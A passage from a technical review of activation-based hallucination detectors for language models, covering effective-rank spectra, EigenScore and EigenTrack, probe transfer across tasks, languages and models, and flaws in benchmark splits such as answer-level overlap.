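| Last | 109.7 | 215.1 | 60.2 | 95.4 | 83.3% |

The paired figures are more informative. Qwen got 138 of the 440 questions wrong on all ten tries, so without pairing, the hallucinated answers can cover more topics than the correct ones. Pairing removes that difference, and the ratio is still nearly 1.6.

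The embedding row suggests that differences in wording cause much of the rest. At that stage, the model has only looked up a vector for each token, so the summary depends only on which tokens the answer contains. The ratio is highest there, at 2.9 with equal numbers and 1.9 with pairing, so the hallucinated answers must already differ in their wording. The later layers reduce the ratio.

The labelling rule, which closely follows HARP's, may contribute to this difference in wording. With a single three-word reference, only answers of two to five words can reach the required ROUGE-L score of 0.7. BLEURT, the alternative test, is more flexible, but it also scores answers higher when they resemble the reference. A hallucinated answer can take any form up to 64 tokens long.

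Length could also affect the spectra through the token summary. In a one-token answer, all the coordinates come from the same activation, but in a longer one, each coordinate's highest value can come from a different token. This could weaken the correlations between coordinates and raise the effective rank. But a wide range of lengths could also add variance along a few directions, which would lower the rank. Comparing answers of equal length would help, but Sharma and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

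Even if the difference isn't due to wording or length, it may not help HaloScope. If both classes had the same total variance, hallucinated answers would have less variance in their leading 64 directions than correct answers have in theirs. The total variance of hallucinated answers would have to be about 21% larger for those amounts to be equal. HaloScope scored 66.8% when Sharma and colleagues ran it on the same model and data set, so the broader spectrum did not make it a strong detector there.

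*Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) reports that correct answers have a smaller local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which activations vary near a given point. Like effective rank, this measure is a poor guide to how far activations lie from the centre, so the result doesn't settle whether hallucinated answers are more spread out. The paper also finds that instruction tuning tends to raise the intrinsic dimension, so a high value isn't always a sign of error.

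*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) compares paired image captions, as Ali and colleagues did, and concludes that hallucination amplifies variance in particular directions. It treats each hallucinated activation as the truthful one plus a difference d, and finds that d varies more in some directions than others. But the truthful activation is also the hallucinated one minus d, and the covariance of the differences is the same either way, so it can't show which class varies more.

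### The nearly identical spectra of supplied answers

Lee and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, using answers supplied to the model. On TruthfulQA, they correlated the 20 largest variances among truthful answers with the 20 largest among hallucinated ones. The correlations were 0.964 for Qwen, 0.980 for Llama and 0.982 for Mistral. They call the spectra near-identical and conclude that the signal is a shift in the mean rather than a difference in covariance.

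A correlation is a poor test of this claim. If every variance were three times as large for hallucinated answers, the correlation would be exactly 1, although a squared score would separate the classes fairly well. Correlation can also miss large differences in shape, because any two lists that start high and fall quickly are strongly correlated. For example, two lists of 20 variances, one proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on and the other to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, have a correlation of 0.96 but effective ranks of 12.5 and 4.0. Lee and colleagues' correlations are therefore compatible with a difference as large as the one in LOTUS's spectra.

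Their neural network, which could have used a difference in spread, did no better than penalised logistic regression. This is better evidence, and it suggests that spread adds little information beyond the mean shift on supplied answers, although a small difference in spread across thousands of directions would be hard to learn from a few thousand examples.

Lee and colleagues also tested CovFisher, which finds the 20 directions where the two covariance matrices differ most, then applies logistic regression to the unsquared positions along them. It scored 83.4%, but because the positions are unsquared, that score reflects differences in the averages and doesn't test whether spread is useful.

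The source of the answers could still explain part of the disagreement. People wrote TruthfulQA's true and false reference answers in much the same style, so there is little reason to expect the false ones to vary more. A model's own errors may vary more because they can include rambling, off-topic or badly formatted answers. The method of summarizing tokens could also matter, because Lee and colleagues used the last token while Sharma and colleagues took the highest values over all tokens.

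The mismatch between supplied and self-written answers in Lee and colleagues' pilot also suggests that the source of the answers matters. But the two papers' comparisons of spectra differ in the data set, the source of the answers, the token summary and the statistic, so they can't show how much each difference contributes.

### EigenScore

The comparisons so far pool answers to different questions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, instead measure the spread of several answers to the same question, on the assumption that a model gives more varied answers when it doesn't know. Their detector, EigenScore, samples K = 10 answers and takes the activation at the last token of each, from the middle layer. It subtracts from each activation the average of that activation's own coordinates. If zᵢ is the result for answer i, and Σ is the K×K matrix with entries zᵢ·zⱼ, then

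EigenScore = (1/K) ln det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ ln λᵢ

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, where I is the identity matrix. The constant α = 0.001 keeps the logarithms finite. A higher score means a greater risk of hallucination.

If two answers are identical and their vectors have length 1, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and the score is −3.1. If the two vectors are instead at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about zero. Chen and colleagues describe EigenScore as a measure of entropy because the logarithm of the covariance matrix's determinant gives the entropy of a normal distribution, apart from constants.

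In their experiments with LLaMA and OPT models, EigenScore beat lexical similarity by up to 5.6 points on CoQA and 8.9 on SQuAD, another reading-comprehension data set. Perplexity did best on TriviaQA, where most answers have only one or two words. EigenScore did less well in later experiments by Sharma and colleagues, where it ranged from 48% to 71%. They generated the ten answers with a form of beam search, which tends to return different strings even when the model is confident, so the spread of the answers may have been less informative.

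Replacing the determinant with effective rank makes little difference. Wang and colleagues did this with ten answers per question, and their average score was only 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than EigenScore's on each of the three models they tested. Semantic entropy was also within about half a point of effective rank on average.

If wrong answers to the same question vary more than right ones, as EigenScore assumes, this could help explain LOTUS's spectra. The variance in a pool of answers is the variance between questions plus the average variance among answers to the same question. The pool of wrong answers would therefore vary more than the pool of right ones, unless the variance between questions offsets the difference.

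The assumption fails when a model repeats the same mistake, as it often does with the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by clipping extreme activations in the next-to-last layer while the model writes, which is meant to make the model less overconfident. EigenScore also gives all ten answers to a question the same score, so it can flag the question as risky but can't identify which answers are wrong.

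### EigenTrack

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) needs only one answer because it measures variation among that answer's tokens. It joins the activations from several layers into one vector for each token and places the vectors for the most recent N tokens in a matrix. As the model generates the answer, EigenTrack repeatedly calculates the SVD of this moving window and summarises it with 22 statistics. These include the largest variances, the ratios between them, and the entropy of the shares of variance, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. Others measure how close the spectrum is to the one that pure noise would produce, the baseline also used in the spiked covariance model.

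A small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learns from labelled examples to classify the sequence of statistics. Its best version had an AUROC of 82% to 94% across seven models. On LLaMA-7B, using all 22 statistics gave 89.4%, and using only the best three gave 78.9%.

Ettori and colleagues report that hallucinated answers have larger leading variances but also higher entropy. They describe the larger variances as a concentration of variance in a few directions, which seems to contradict the higher entropy. Both results can be true if hallucinated answers have more total variance and it is spread more evenly across directions. For example, if the variances are 6, 1 and 1 for a truthful answer and 8, 6 and 6 for a hallucinated one, the largest variance rises from 6 to 8, but its share of the total falls from 75% to 40%.

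The labels make this result hard to interpret. For each passage, Ettori and colleagues asked the model the original question and an unrelated question that another model had generated. They treated replies to the original question as factual and replies to the unrelated question as hallucinated, and used a language model as a judge. EigenTrack could therefore score well by detecting whether the question fits the passage. Its AUROC rose sharply within the first few tokens, which they interpret as an early sign of hallucination. But the mismatch is already in the prompt before the model writes anything.

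### Separating a mean shift from a difference in spread

A decisive experiment would remove the difference in averages and test whether the squared score still works. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) did something similar with token entropies instead of activations. In 72 of 80 combinations of model and data set, the distribution of entropies differed significantly between faithful and hallucinated answers. After adjustment to give the two groups equal averages, the distributions differed in all 80.

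However, the second result may partly come from the centring. Token entropy can't be negative, and many tokens have an entropy near zero. Suppose 70% of tokens in each group are near zero, and the group averages are 0.3 and 0.4. Centring moves the two near-zero clusters to about −0.3 and −0.4, which creates a large difference between distributions that were similar. Positions along a direction in activation space have no lower limit, so the approach should work better there.

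For activations, the experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Have one model write several answers to each question, and keep questions with both correct and hallucinated answers. Draw one of each, with similar lengths. Add a supplied true answer and a supplied false answer to the same questions.
2. Record both the last token's activation and the highest values over all tokens, at the same layer.
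3. On half the questions, find the leading directions and the average of each class, separately for each source and token summary.
4. On the other half, subtract from each answer the average of its own class, and rank the answers by squared distance from the origin along those directions.
5. Repeat the procedure with the labels shuffled within each question, to find out what errors in the estimated averages would produce by themselves.

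The fourth step uses the labels of the test answers, so it is a diagnostic and not a detector. The possible explanations predict different AUROCs:

| Score | Only the averages differ | Only the spread differs |
|---|---|---|
| Position along δ, without subtracting class averages | Above 50% | About 50% |
| Squared distance, after subtracting class averages | About 50% | Above 50% if hallucinated answers vary more |

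Both scores would be above 50% if the classes differed in both respects. If the squared score worked on the model's own answers but not on supplied ones, with the same token summary, the source of the answers would explain the disagreement between Sharma and colleagues and Lee and colleagues. If it worked with the highest values over all tokens but not with the last token, the choice of token summary would explain the disagreement, and HaloScope, which uses the last token, could not rely on the difference in spread.

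## Whether a subspace transfers to other tasks and models

Nearly all the scores so far come from detectors that researchers fitted and tested on the same data set and model. In use, a detector has to handle questions that its designers didn't collect, and its owner may replace the language model every few months. If truthful and hallucinated answers differ along the same few directions across tasks and models, researchers could find those directions once and reuse them, but if each task has its own directions, every new task needs new data and probably new labels.

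### HaloScope's borrowed subspace

The 2024 HaloScope experiments gave encouraging evidence that a subspace can transfer between datasets. Du and colleagues computed the leading singular vectors from LLaMA-2-7b-chat's answers to TriviaQA and applied them to its answers to TruthfulQA. The AUROC was 76.26%, compared with 78.64% for TruthfulQA's own singular vectors. That gap is within the margin of error for such a small test set, and the TriviaQA subspace still beat the best competing method by eight points.

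However, only the subspace came from TriviaQA. Du and colleagues used it to compute membership scores for the unlabelled TruthfulQA answers, then trained a new classifier on those answers. The final detector had therefore been trained on answers from the task it was tested on.

Retraining can make up for a poor subspace. Suppose that a share a of the suspected hallucinations really are hallucinated, as are a share b of the suspected truthful answers. If the sorting errors are otherwise random, the average activations of the two sets differ by

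(a − b)δ

where δ is TruthfulQA's own mean-difference direction. If a is 40% and b is 10%, the difference is 0.3δ, which is shorter than δ but points the same way. A TriviaQA subspace that sorts answers only somewhat better than chance could thus still lead the classifier to TruthfulQA's own direction.

The two subspaces may also be similar for reasons unrelated to truth, because one model's short answers to two sets of English questions probably vary in similar ways. Repeating the experiment with a subspace from unrelated text would show how much the TriviaQA answers contributed. Applying the TriviaQA classifier to TruthfulQA without retraining would be a stricter test of transfer.

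### Probes for seven tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested whole probes instead. They used seven sets of questions: TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA on general knowledge, SQuAD on reading comprehension, BioASQ on biology, SVAMP on simple arithmetic and GSM8K on harder mathematical word problems. They trained a penalised logistic regression on each set to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they report similar results for an earlier layer and for two other models.

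The probes transferred fairly well among the three general-knowledge sets but usually did much worse elsewhere. This would make sense if the probes detected recall, which matters less in arithmetic. However, such probes would miss associated hallucinations even where they transferred.

Azizian and colleagues explain the failures by the angles between the probes' weight vectors. The cosine of the angle is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks and above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ. Pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

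"Orthogonal" is a little strong for these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.01. A correlation of 0.59 means the cosines account for only 35% of the variation in transfer.

A second comparison used sparse probes, which are trained so that most weights are exactly zero. They detected errors about as well as the ordinary probes, but for most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates. This low overlap is weaker evidence of a difference between tasks than it seems, because sparse probes can be unstable even on a single task. When Lee and colleagues selected coordinates in a similar way on five overlapping portions of the same data, only four of the top 20 appeared every time. If many coordinates hold the same information, chance partly determines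 which ones a sparse probe keeps.

Azizian and colleagues then checked whether the probes from six tasks could be combined into a good probe for the seventh. They restricted the new probe's weights to

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

where θ₁ to θ₆ are the weight vectors from the other tasks. All such combinations make up the span of the six vectors. Using labelled answers from the seventh task, they fitted only the six α's and a constant. This probe did worse than an unrestricted one, so the best direction for the seventh task lay at least partly outside the span.

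More data from other tasks didn't solve the problem. A linear probe trained on answers from all six fell well short of one trained on the target task. A nonlinear detector with 16 small networks and a gate to choose among them did no better than the probe trained on all six, even with settings chosen on the target task. The linear probe's lack of flexibility therefore seems unlikely to explain the shortfall.

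But a single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes, and adding up the seven weight vectors worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues take the success of the sum as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere with each other. This doesn't follow, because seven identical directions would also add up without interference, and only directions that partly oppose each other would cancel.

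The sum can also work when the directions really are orthogonal. Suppose that hallucinated answers are shifted along the first coordinate in arithmetic and the second in biology, and that answers to each task hardly vary along the other task's coordinate. The direction (1, 1) then works for both tasks, but not for a third task where the shift is along the third coordinate. One direction can therefore work for many tasks, but finding it requires labels from each of them.

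Azizian and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that most tasks formed separate clusters, while the difference between right and wrong answers was much less visible. δ could still be the same inside every cluster, so separate clusters don't imply separate truth directions. The clusters are a bigger problem for HaloScope, because SVD on a mixture of tasks would probably find the differences between tasks first.

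A more cautious cut-off can reduce the number of wrong answers accepted on a new task, but it also rejects many correct ones. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and aimed to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh. They compared the default cut-off with two forms of conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off using held-out labelled answers.

| Cut-off | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
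|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Only the last version stayed below 30% at the 80th percentile, and it rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. Conformal prediction moves the cut-off without changing how the probe ranks the answers, so it can't fix a direction that doesn't fit the task.

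### Mean differences between data sets

Lee and colleagues compared δ across their three sets of supplied answers, TruthfulQA and two dialogue sets. When they split TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories, the cosine between the two halves' δ's averaged 0.849 over three models. The cosine between δ's from different sets averaged only 0.116. Sampling noise can't explain such a low figure, since TruthfulQA is the smallest of the three sets and even half of it gives a fairly stable δ.

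A simple calculation shows what these cosines could mean for detection. If activations vary equally in all directions within each class, using another data set's δ multiplies the separation D by the cosine. With D = 1.5 on the data set's own δ, the results are:

| Cosine | Remaining separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 86% |
| 0.849 | 1.27 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 70% |
| 0.116 | 0.17 | 55% |

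Lee and colleagues consider two explanations for the low cosines. The data sets may contain different kinds of hallucination, each with its own direction, or they may differ in format and other incidental features. Lee and colleagues favour the first explanation because the cosine between two halves of TruthfulQA is seven times higher than the cosine between data sets. But the two halves also share a format, a source and a writing style, so we would expect a high cosine between them under either explanation. A more informative test would vary the format while keeping the kind of error fixed, and vice versa.

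Lee and colleagues adapted Mistral-7B probes to a new data set using 500 labelled examples from it. The adapted probes still had a lower average AUROC than probes trained on the target data set (70.3% compared with 93.1%). They describe this as rapid recovery, which seems generous. A probe trained from scratch on the same 500 examples would show whether the original data set helped at all.

Detectors for free-form answers may transfer better. Lee and colleagues cite *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) as a detector that generalises across data sets when models write their own answers. They consider this consistent with their cosines, because a detector that reweights several directions can succeed even when the δ's are nearly orthogonal. The sum of seven probes is an example of how this could happen. However, the models in Azizian and colleagues' experiments also wrote their own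 answers, so free-form generation alone can't explain why one detector transfers and others don't.

### Near-chance results on new data

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found even larger drops. They trained or tuned detectors for LLaMA-2-7B on RAGTruth, a human-labelled collection of answers based on supplied material, and tested them on SQuAD. One detector, ReDeEP, combines the model's attention to the supplied text with a measure of how much its feed-forward networks change the prediction. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a small number of active features.

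| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.5% | 51.4% |
| SAPLMA | 74.9% | 55.2% |
| ReDeEP | 73.2% | 51.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| Random forest | 69.9% | 50.3% |

The RAGTruth column exaggerates the drop, because detectors can score well there by using the type of task as a shortcut. Within each of its three tasks (question answering, summarisation and writing text from structured data), the linear probe scored between 64% and 69%. Even from that lower starting point, a drop to 51% would leave the detector useless.

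In another test, Dubanowska and colleagues trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on the others. The linear probe averaged 58% on its training task and 52% on the other two. The probes were already weak on their own tasks because the researchers had chosen the layer for RAGTruth as a whole, so this test can't show much about transfer.

The AUROC figures may also understate how well the linear probe and random forest rank answers. In the transfer tests, their AUROC nearly always matches the reported recall to within about a percentage point, as it would if Dubanowska and colleagues had computed it from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. A probe that ranked SQuAD answers correctly but put nearly all of them on the same side of its cut-off would then get an AUROC of about 50%. SAPLMA's results don't show this pattern and are also poor, so the main conclusion probably still holds.

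Even methods without trained weights can depend on the data set used to tune them. When Dubanowska and colleagues tuned ReDeEP's settings for LLaMA-3-8B on RAGTruth, the method scored 50% on Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied text. It scored 62% with settings tuned on Dolly itself. HaloScope's settings could also depend on the tuning data.

### Orthogonal directions within a shared subspace

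These results are strong evidence against one truth direction that works everywhere, but much weaker evidence against a larger subspace that contains a different direction for each task. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal but lie in the same plane.

Lee and colleagues' cosines are compatible with such a subspace. If the δ's pointed in random directions within a shared subspace of k dimensions, the average size of the cosine between two of them would be about

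√(2/(πk))

For k = 4,096, this gives 0.012. The measured average of 0.116 is nine times as large and matches the value for k = 47. This shows that nearly orthogonal directions could lie in a subspace with only about 1% of the dimensions. It doesn't prove that a 47-dimensional truth subspace exists, because data sets may also share differences in length or style that make their δ's more alike.

Azizian and colleagues' span test could easily miss a 47-dimensional subspace. The span of six random directions in 47 dimensions contains, on average, only 6/47, or 13%, of the squared length of a seventh. Reaching 90% would take about 42 tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest building a detector from the span of several data sets' δ's but don't test it. By the same calculation, three data sets would be far too few.

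Cosines between probe weights can also make two probes look more different than they are. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but if the two coordinates almost always rise and fall together, the probes will rank answers in nearly the same order. Comparing the probes' scores on the same answers would avoid this problem.

A convincing test for a shared subspace would need many more tasks:

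1. Collect a model's own answers to several dozen tasks, varying topic, format and kind of error separately, and set some tasks aside.
2. Estimate δ for each remaining task, scale each δ to length 1, and use SVD to find the k directions that best fit them.
3. Measure how much of each held-out task's δ lies in those directions. The share should level off at a high value as more tasks are added.
4. Train a probe within the subspace using a few labels from a held-out task. It should come close to an unrestricted probe trained on many labels.

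Both measurements should also be made on the k leading principal components of the same activations, for comparison. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 100 ordinary SVD directions contained most of the signal, so a large subspace could do well on both measurements without being specific to hallucination.

Even if a subspace passed, building a detector for a new task would still require labels from that task to find the right direction within the subspace, though probably far fewer, because the probe would fit 47 weights instead of 4,096.

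### Mixed languages

A probe may transfer better across languages than across tasks. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, studied Hinglish, in which speakers mix Hindi and English within a sentence. Singh took 2,242 Hindi questions with supporting passages and replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with English translations, aiming to replace 40% of them. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered the Hinglish versions, the Hindi originals and 1,190 English questions.

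Linear probes trained only on Hindi or only on English answers had an AUROC of 88% to 99% on the Hinglish answers. The Hindi-trained probe did better in all six combinations of model and token position. Singh suggests this is because the Hinglish sentences keep their Hindi grammar and most of their Hindi words.

A simpler explanation for Hindi's advantage is that the probe could partly be recognising questions that the model gets wrong, since every Hinglish question is an edited version of a Hindi question the probe trained on. This is less of a problem for the English-trained probe, because the English set has only about half as many questions.

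The labels are also very unbalanced. Singh counts an answer as faithful if its words overlap enough with the reference answer. By this rule, 61% of Mistral's English answers were faithful, but only 17 of its 2,242 Hindi answers were. Some of the others may have been correct but in the wrong language, since a correct English answer shares no words with a Hindi reference. If so, a probe could score well by detecting the answer's language.

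Llama's results are more reliable because about 24% of its Hindi and Hinglish answers were faithful. At the last token of the answer, its English-trained probe scored 92.4% on Hinglish, 2.5 points below a probe trained on Hinglish. The signal therefore seems to persist under this kind of word substitution, at least when the task stays the same. Real Hinglish has more varied spellings and switches languages in less predictable places. Singh calls testing on it the most important next step.

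### From one model to another

A subspace found in one model can't be applied directly to another, because the models' activations may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the same coordinate can represent different things. LOTUS removes the difference in length by reducing every answer to 896 numbers. But SVD computes those coordinates separately for each model, so their order and signs can differ. If a coordinate is positive for one model's hallucinated answers and negative for the other's, a detector trained on one model and applied unchanged to the other will count that coordinate toward the wrong label.

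Sharma and colleagues therefore learned a map from the coordinates of the new model to those of the model on which they had trained the detector. Both models read the same answers, written by the new model, which gave a pair of 896-number descriptions for each answer. A linear regression with an L2 penalty then fitted

φ_old ≈ Wφ_new + b

where φ_old and φ_new are the two descriptions, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. This step uses no truth labels. When the new model writes another answer, the map converts its description and the old detector scores the result.

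| Old model → new model | Data set | Detector trained on new model | Transferred with map | Transferred without map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → LLaMA-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 89.2% | 87.4% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → LLaMA-3.1-8B | TyDiQA-GP | 82.5% | 77.3% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 87.8% | 82.9% | 58.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | TyDiQA-GP | 87.8% | 81.8% | 44.4% |

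With the map, the transferred detector came within 1.8 to 6.0 points of one trained on the new model's labels. Without the map, its AUROC on TyDiQA-GP fell below 50%. The mapped detector had an AUROC of 78% to 85% when ranking answers to the same question, so it did more than recognise difficult questions.

This is good evidence that two models arrange the relevant information in linearly related ways, at least for the same kind of question. A company that replaces its model could keep its old labels. It would need to run the old model on a collection of the new model's answers to fit the map, but not on each answer it later checks.

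The map doesn't solve the problem of transfer between tasks. Sharma and colleagues fitted it on training answers from the same data set as the test answers, and W has about 800,000 entries, so the map could easily be specific to that data set. Fitting the map on TriviaQA and testing the transferred detector on TyDiQA-GP would show whether the relation between the two models holds beyond one data set.

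## What the benchmark scores measure

Published scores for one method can differ by 20 points or more on the same data set. In 2024, HaloScope scored 78.64% on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat. When Sharma and colleagues ran it for comparison with LOTUS, it scored 63.62% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 69.37% with LLaMA-3.1-8B. On TyDiQA-GP, HaloScope originally scored 94%, but in their runs it scored 67% and 52% with the same two models. HARP scored 77.54% and 79.58% on the same two sets of TruthfulQA answers.

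The later experiments used newer models, ten answers per question instead of one, and a different labelling rule. The people who ran them also had a competing method, HARP, to promote. Their implementation appendix describes how they ran HARP but not how they chose HaloScope's layer, number of directions or threshold.

Bias alone is a poor explanation, though. Park, Du and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote HaloScope, got 70.6% on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-3.1-8b, only about a point more than Sharma and colleagues. With Qwen-2.5-7b they got 81.3%, nearly 18 points more than Sharma and colleagues.

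Perplexity has nothing to train or tune, but its score still depends heavily on the experimental set-up. On TriviaQA with versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, it scored 51% in the LOTUS experiments, 76% in HARP's and 91% in those of Li and colleagues. Some of this range comes from the model version, since the first figure is for the base model and the last for the instruction-tuned one. The rest must come from differences in the prompts, answer generation, labels and choice of test answers. A difference between two detectors' scores therefore means little unless both were tested on the same answers with the same labels.

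### Answers to one question on both sides of the split

When each question has ten answers, researchers can split the data in two ways. A question-level split puts all ten answers to a question in either the training set or the test set. An answer-level split assigns each answer separately, so the detector can train on seven answers to a question and be tested on the other three.

Suppose that question A has eight truthful answers and two hallucinated ones, and question B has two truthful and eight hallucinated. For each question, half the answers of each kind go into training and the rest into the test set. A detector that learns only how often each question's answers were hallucinated will give every answer to A a risk of 0.2 and every answer to B a risk of 0.8. The test set has five truthful answers, four of them to A, and five hallucinated ones, four of them to B. Of the 25 truthful-hallucinated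 pairs, the detector orders 16 correctly, ties on eight and gets one wrong. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 80%, although it uses no information about the answers themselves. On questions that were not in training, the same detector would do no better than chance.

HARP's released code uses an answer-level split. With three-quarters of the answers in training, the chance that a question has answers on both sides is

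1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 94%

Sharma and colleagues ran the code on their own answers under both kinds of split.

| Model | Data set | HARP, published | HARP, answer-level re-run | HARP, question-level re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ Open | 84.0% | 81.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 88.1% | 85.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 92.8% | 92.5% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TyDiQA-GP | 88.4% | 91.8% | 79.9% |
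| LLaMA-3.1-8B | NQ Open | 89.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 88.5% | 84.8% | 79.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 92.9% | 88.1% | 82.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | TyDiQA-GP | 86.6% | 85.7% | 75.0% |

The answer-level re-runs with Qwen come close to the published scores, so they seem faithful. With LLaMA, the scores are one to five points lower than published, and Sharma and colleagues could not find the cause. Changing only the split lowers HARP's score by another 4 to 13 points.

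HARP's test set allows another shortcut because the questions that the model never answered correctly appear only there. With Qwen on TyDiQA-GP, 138 such questions supply 1,380 hallucinated test answers. The other 302 questions supply about 755 test answers, including all the truthful ones, and under an answer-level split practically all of these questions also appear in training. A detector that only distinguished questions in the training set from new ones would therefore have an AUROC of at least 82%. A classifier can't learn this rule directly because it never trains on unfamiliar questions, but it gets some of the same benefit if it memorizes low risk scores for familiar ones.

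The answer-level split raised the scores of every trained detector, by 2 to 12 points for LOTUS and 1 to 5 for ACT-ViT, the small transformer. These unequal gains changed the ranking on TyDiQA-GP, where HARP scored higher than ACT-ViT with both language models under the answer-level split and lower with both under the question-level split. Sharma and colleagues reported results from the question-level split, which lowered their own headline figures too. On TruthfulQA with Qwen, LOTUS scored 87.8% under that split and 94.0% under the answer-level split.

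Methods that don't train on truth labels, such as EigenScore and perplexity, gain nothing from the overlap, so it inflates HARP's published leads over them. Under the question-level split, HARP still beat the best of the six label-free methods in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 13 points. The overlap might also affect HARP's ablation, in which the trailing directions did far better than random ones. If the ablation used the released split, some of that difference could reflect how well each set of directions identifies the question.

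None of this explains HaloScope's lower scores. Du and colleagues divided their data by question in the first place.

### Ranking answers to the same question

Splitting the data by question stops a detector from memorising particular questions, but it can still learn what difficult questions look like. If a model usually gets questions about obscure people wrong, a detector can score well by recognising those questions. This raises ordinary AUROC because most of the pairs it compares consist of a hallucinated answer to one question and a truthful answer to another.

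Within-question AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with every truthful answer to the same question, so it uses only questions that have both kinds. The score is the share of these pairs in which the detector gives the hallucinated answer the higher risk, counting ties as half. In the example above, the detector gives all answers to a question the same risk, so every pair is a tie and the score falls from 80% to 50%.

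A question with five truthful and five hallucinated answers contributes 25 pairs, while one with nine truthful answers and one hallucinated answer contributes nine. The measure therefore gives the most weight to questions that the model gets right about half the time.

| Model and data set | HARP, all pairs | HARP, within question | ACT-ViT, all pairs | ACT-ViT, within question | LOTUS, all pairs | LOTUS, within question |
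|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 77.5% | 67.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | 79.9% | 82.7% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| LLaMA, TruthfulQA | 79.6% | 67.8% | 89.1% | 83.5% | 89.2% | 82.7% |
| LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 82.5% | 81.3% |

On TruthfulQA, all three detectors do worse within questions. HARP loses the most, at 10 to 12 points, so LOTUS's lead over it grows from about 10 points to more than 14. On TyDiQA-GP, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, the two measures give nearly the same results, and LOTUS's lead over HARP shrinks from about 8 points to 5.

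The order changes in two places, with HARP passing ACT-ViT on TyDiQA-GP with Qwen and ACT-ViT passing LOTUS on TruthfulQA with LLaMA. Both margins are under one point, while the scores vary by one to three points between random splits. Sharma and colleagues had also cut ACT-ViT's token positions from the default 100 to 20. With all 100, ACT-ViT scored 85.3% within questions on TyDiQA-GP with Qwen, back above HARP.

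Ordinary AUROC is suitable for evaluating warning labels on doubtful answers, since these can reasonably reflect the difficulty of the question. Picking the best of ten drafts, or arguing that a subspace records whether an answer is true, requires the within-question figure.

No such figure exists for HaloScope. Sharma and colleagues leave out HaloScope and the other label-free methods because, they say, these methods give one score per question and so get 50% automatically. But the published HaloScope scores each question-answer pair, so it can give two answers to the same question different scores. If the re-run gave all ten answers the same score, it also put HaloScope at a disadvantage on the ordinary AUROC.

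### HaloScope on 17 data sets

The OpenHalDet benchmark of June 2026 avoids some of these problems by running 16 detectors on the same answers with the same labels. It covers 17 data sets and four main models. Sharon Li co-wrote both OpenHalDet and HaloScope. OpenHalDet scores one main answer per question, so no question can have answers on both sides of the split. The table gives HaloScope's AUROC by task.

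| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 data sets) | 60.6% | 60.9% | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 61.3% | 57.7% | 56.6% | 57.5% |
| Summarisation | 51.7% | 54.0% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
| Mathematics (2) | 64.0% | 64.4% | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Science | 58.9% | 57.0% | 52.9% | 60.6% |
| Code (2) | 65.0% | 65.0% | 53.1% | 50.9% |
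| Tool use | 62.1% | 59.4% | 56.8% | 57.1% |
| Multilingual reading | 67.2% | 69.7% | 58.7% | 62.4% |
| Average of all 17 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 58.5% | 57.9% |

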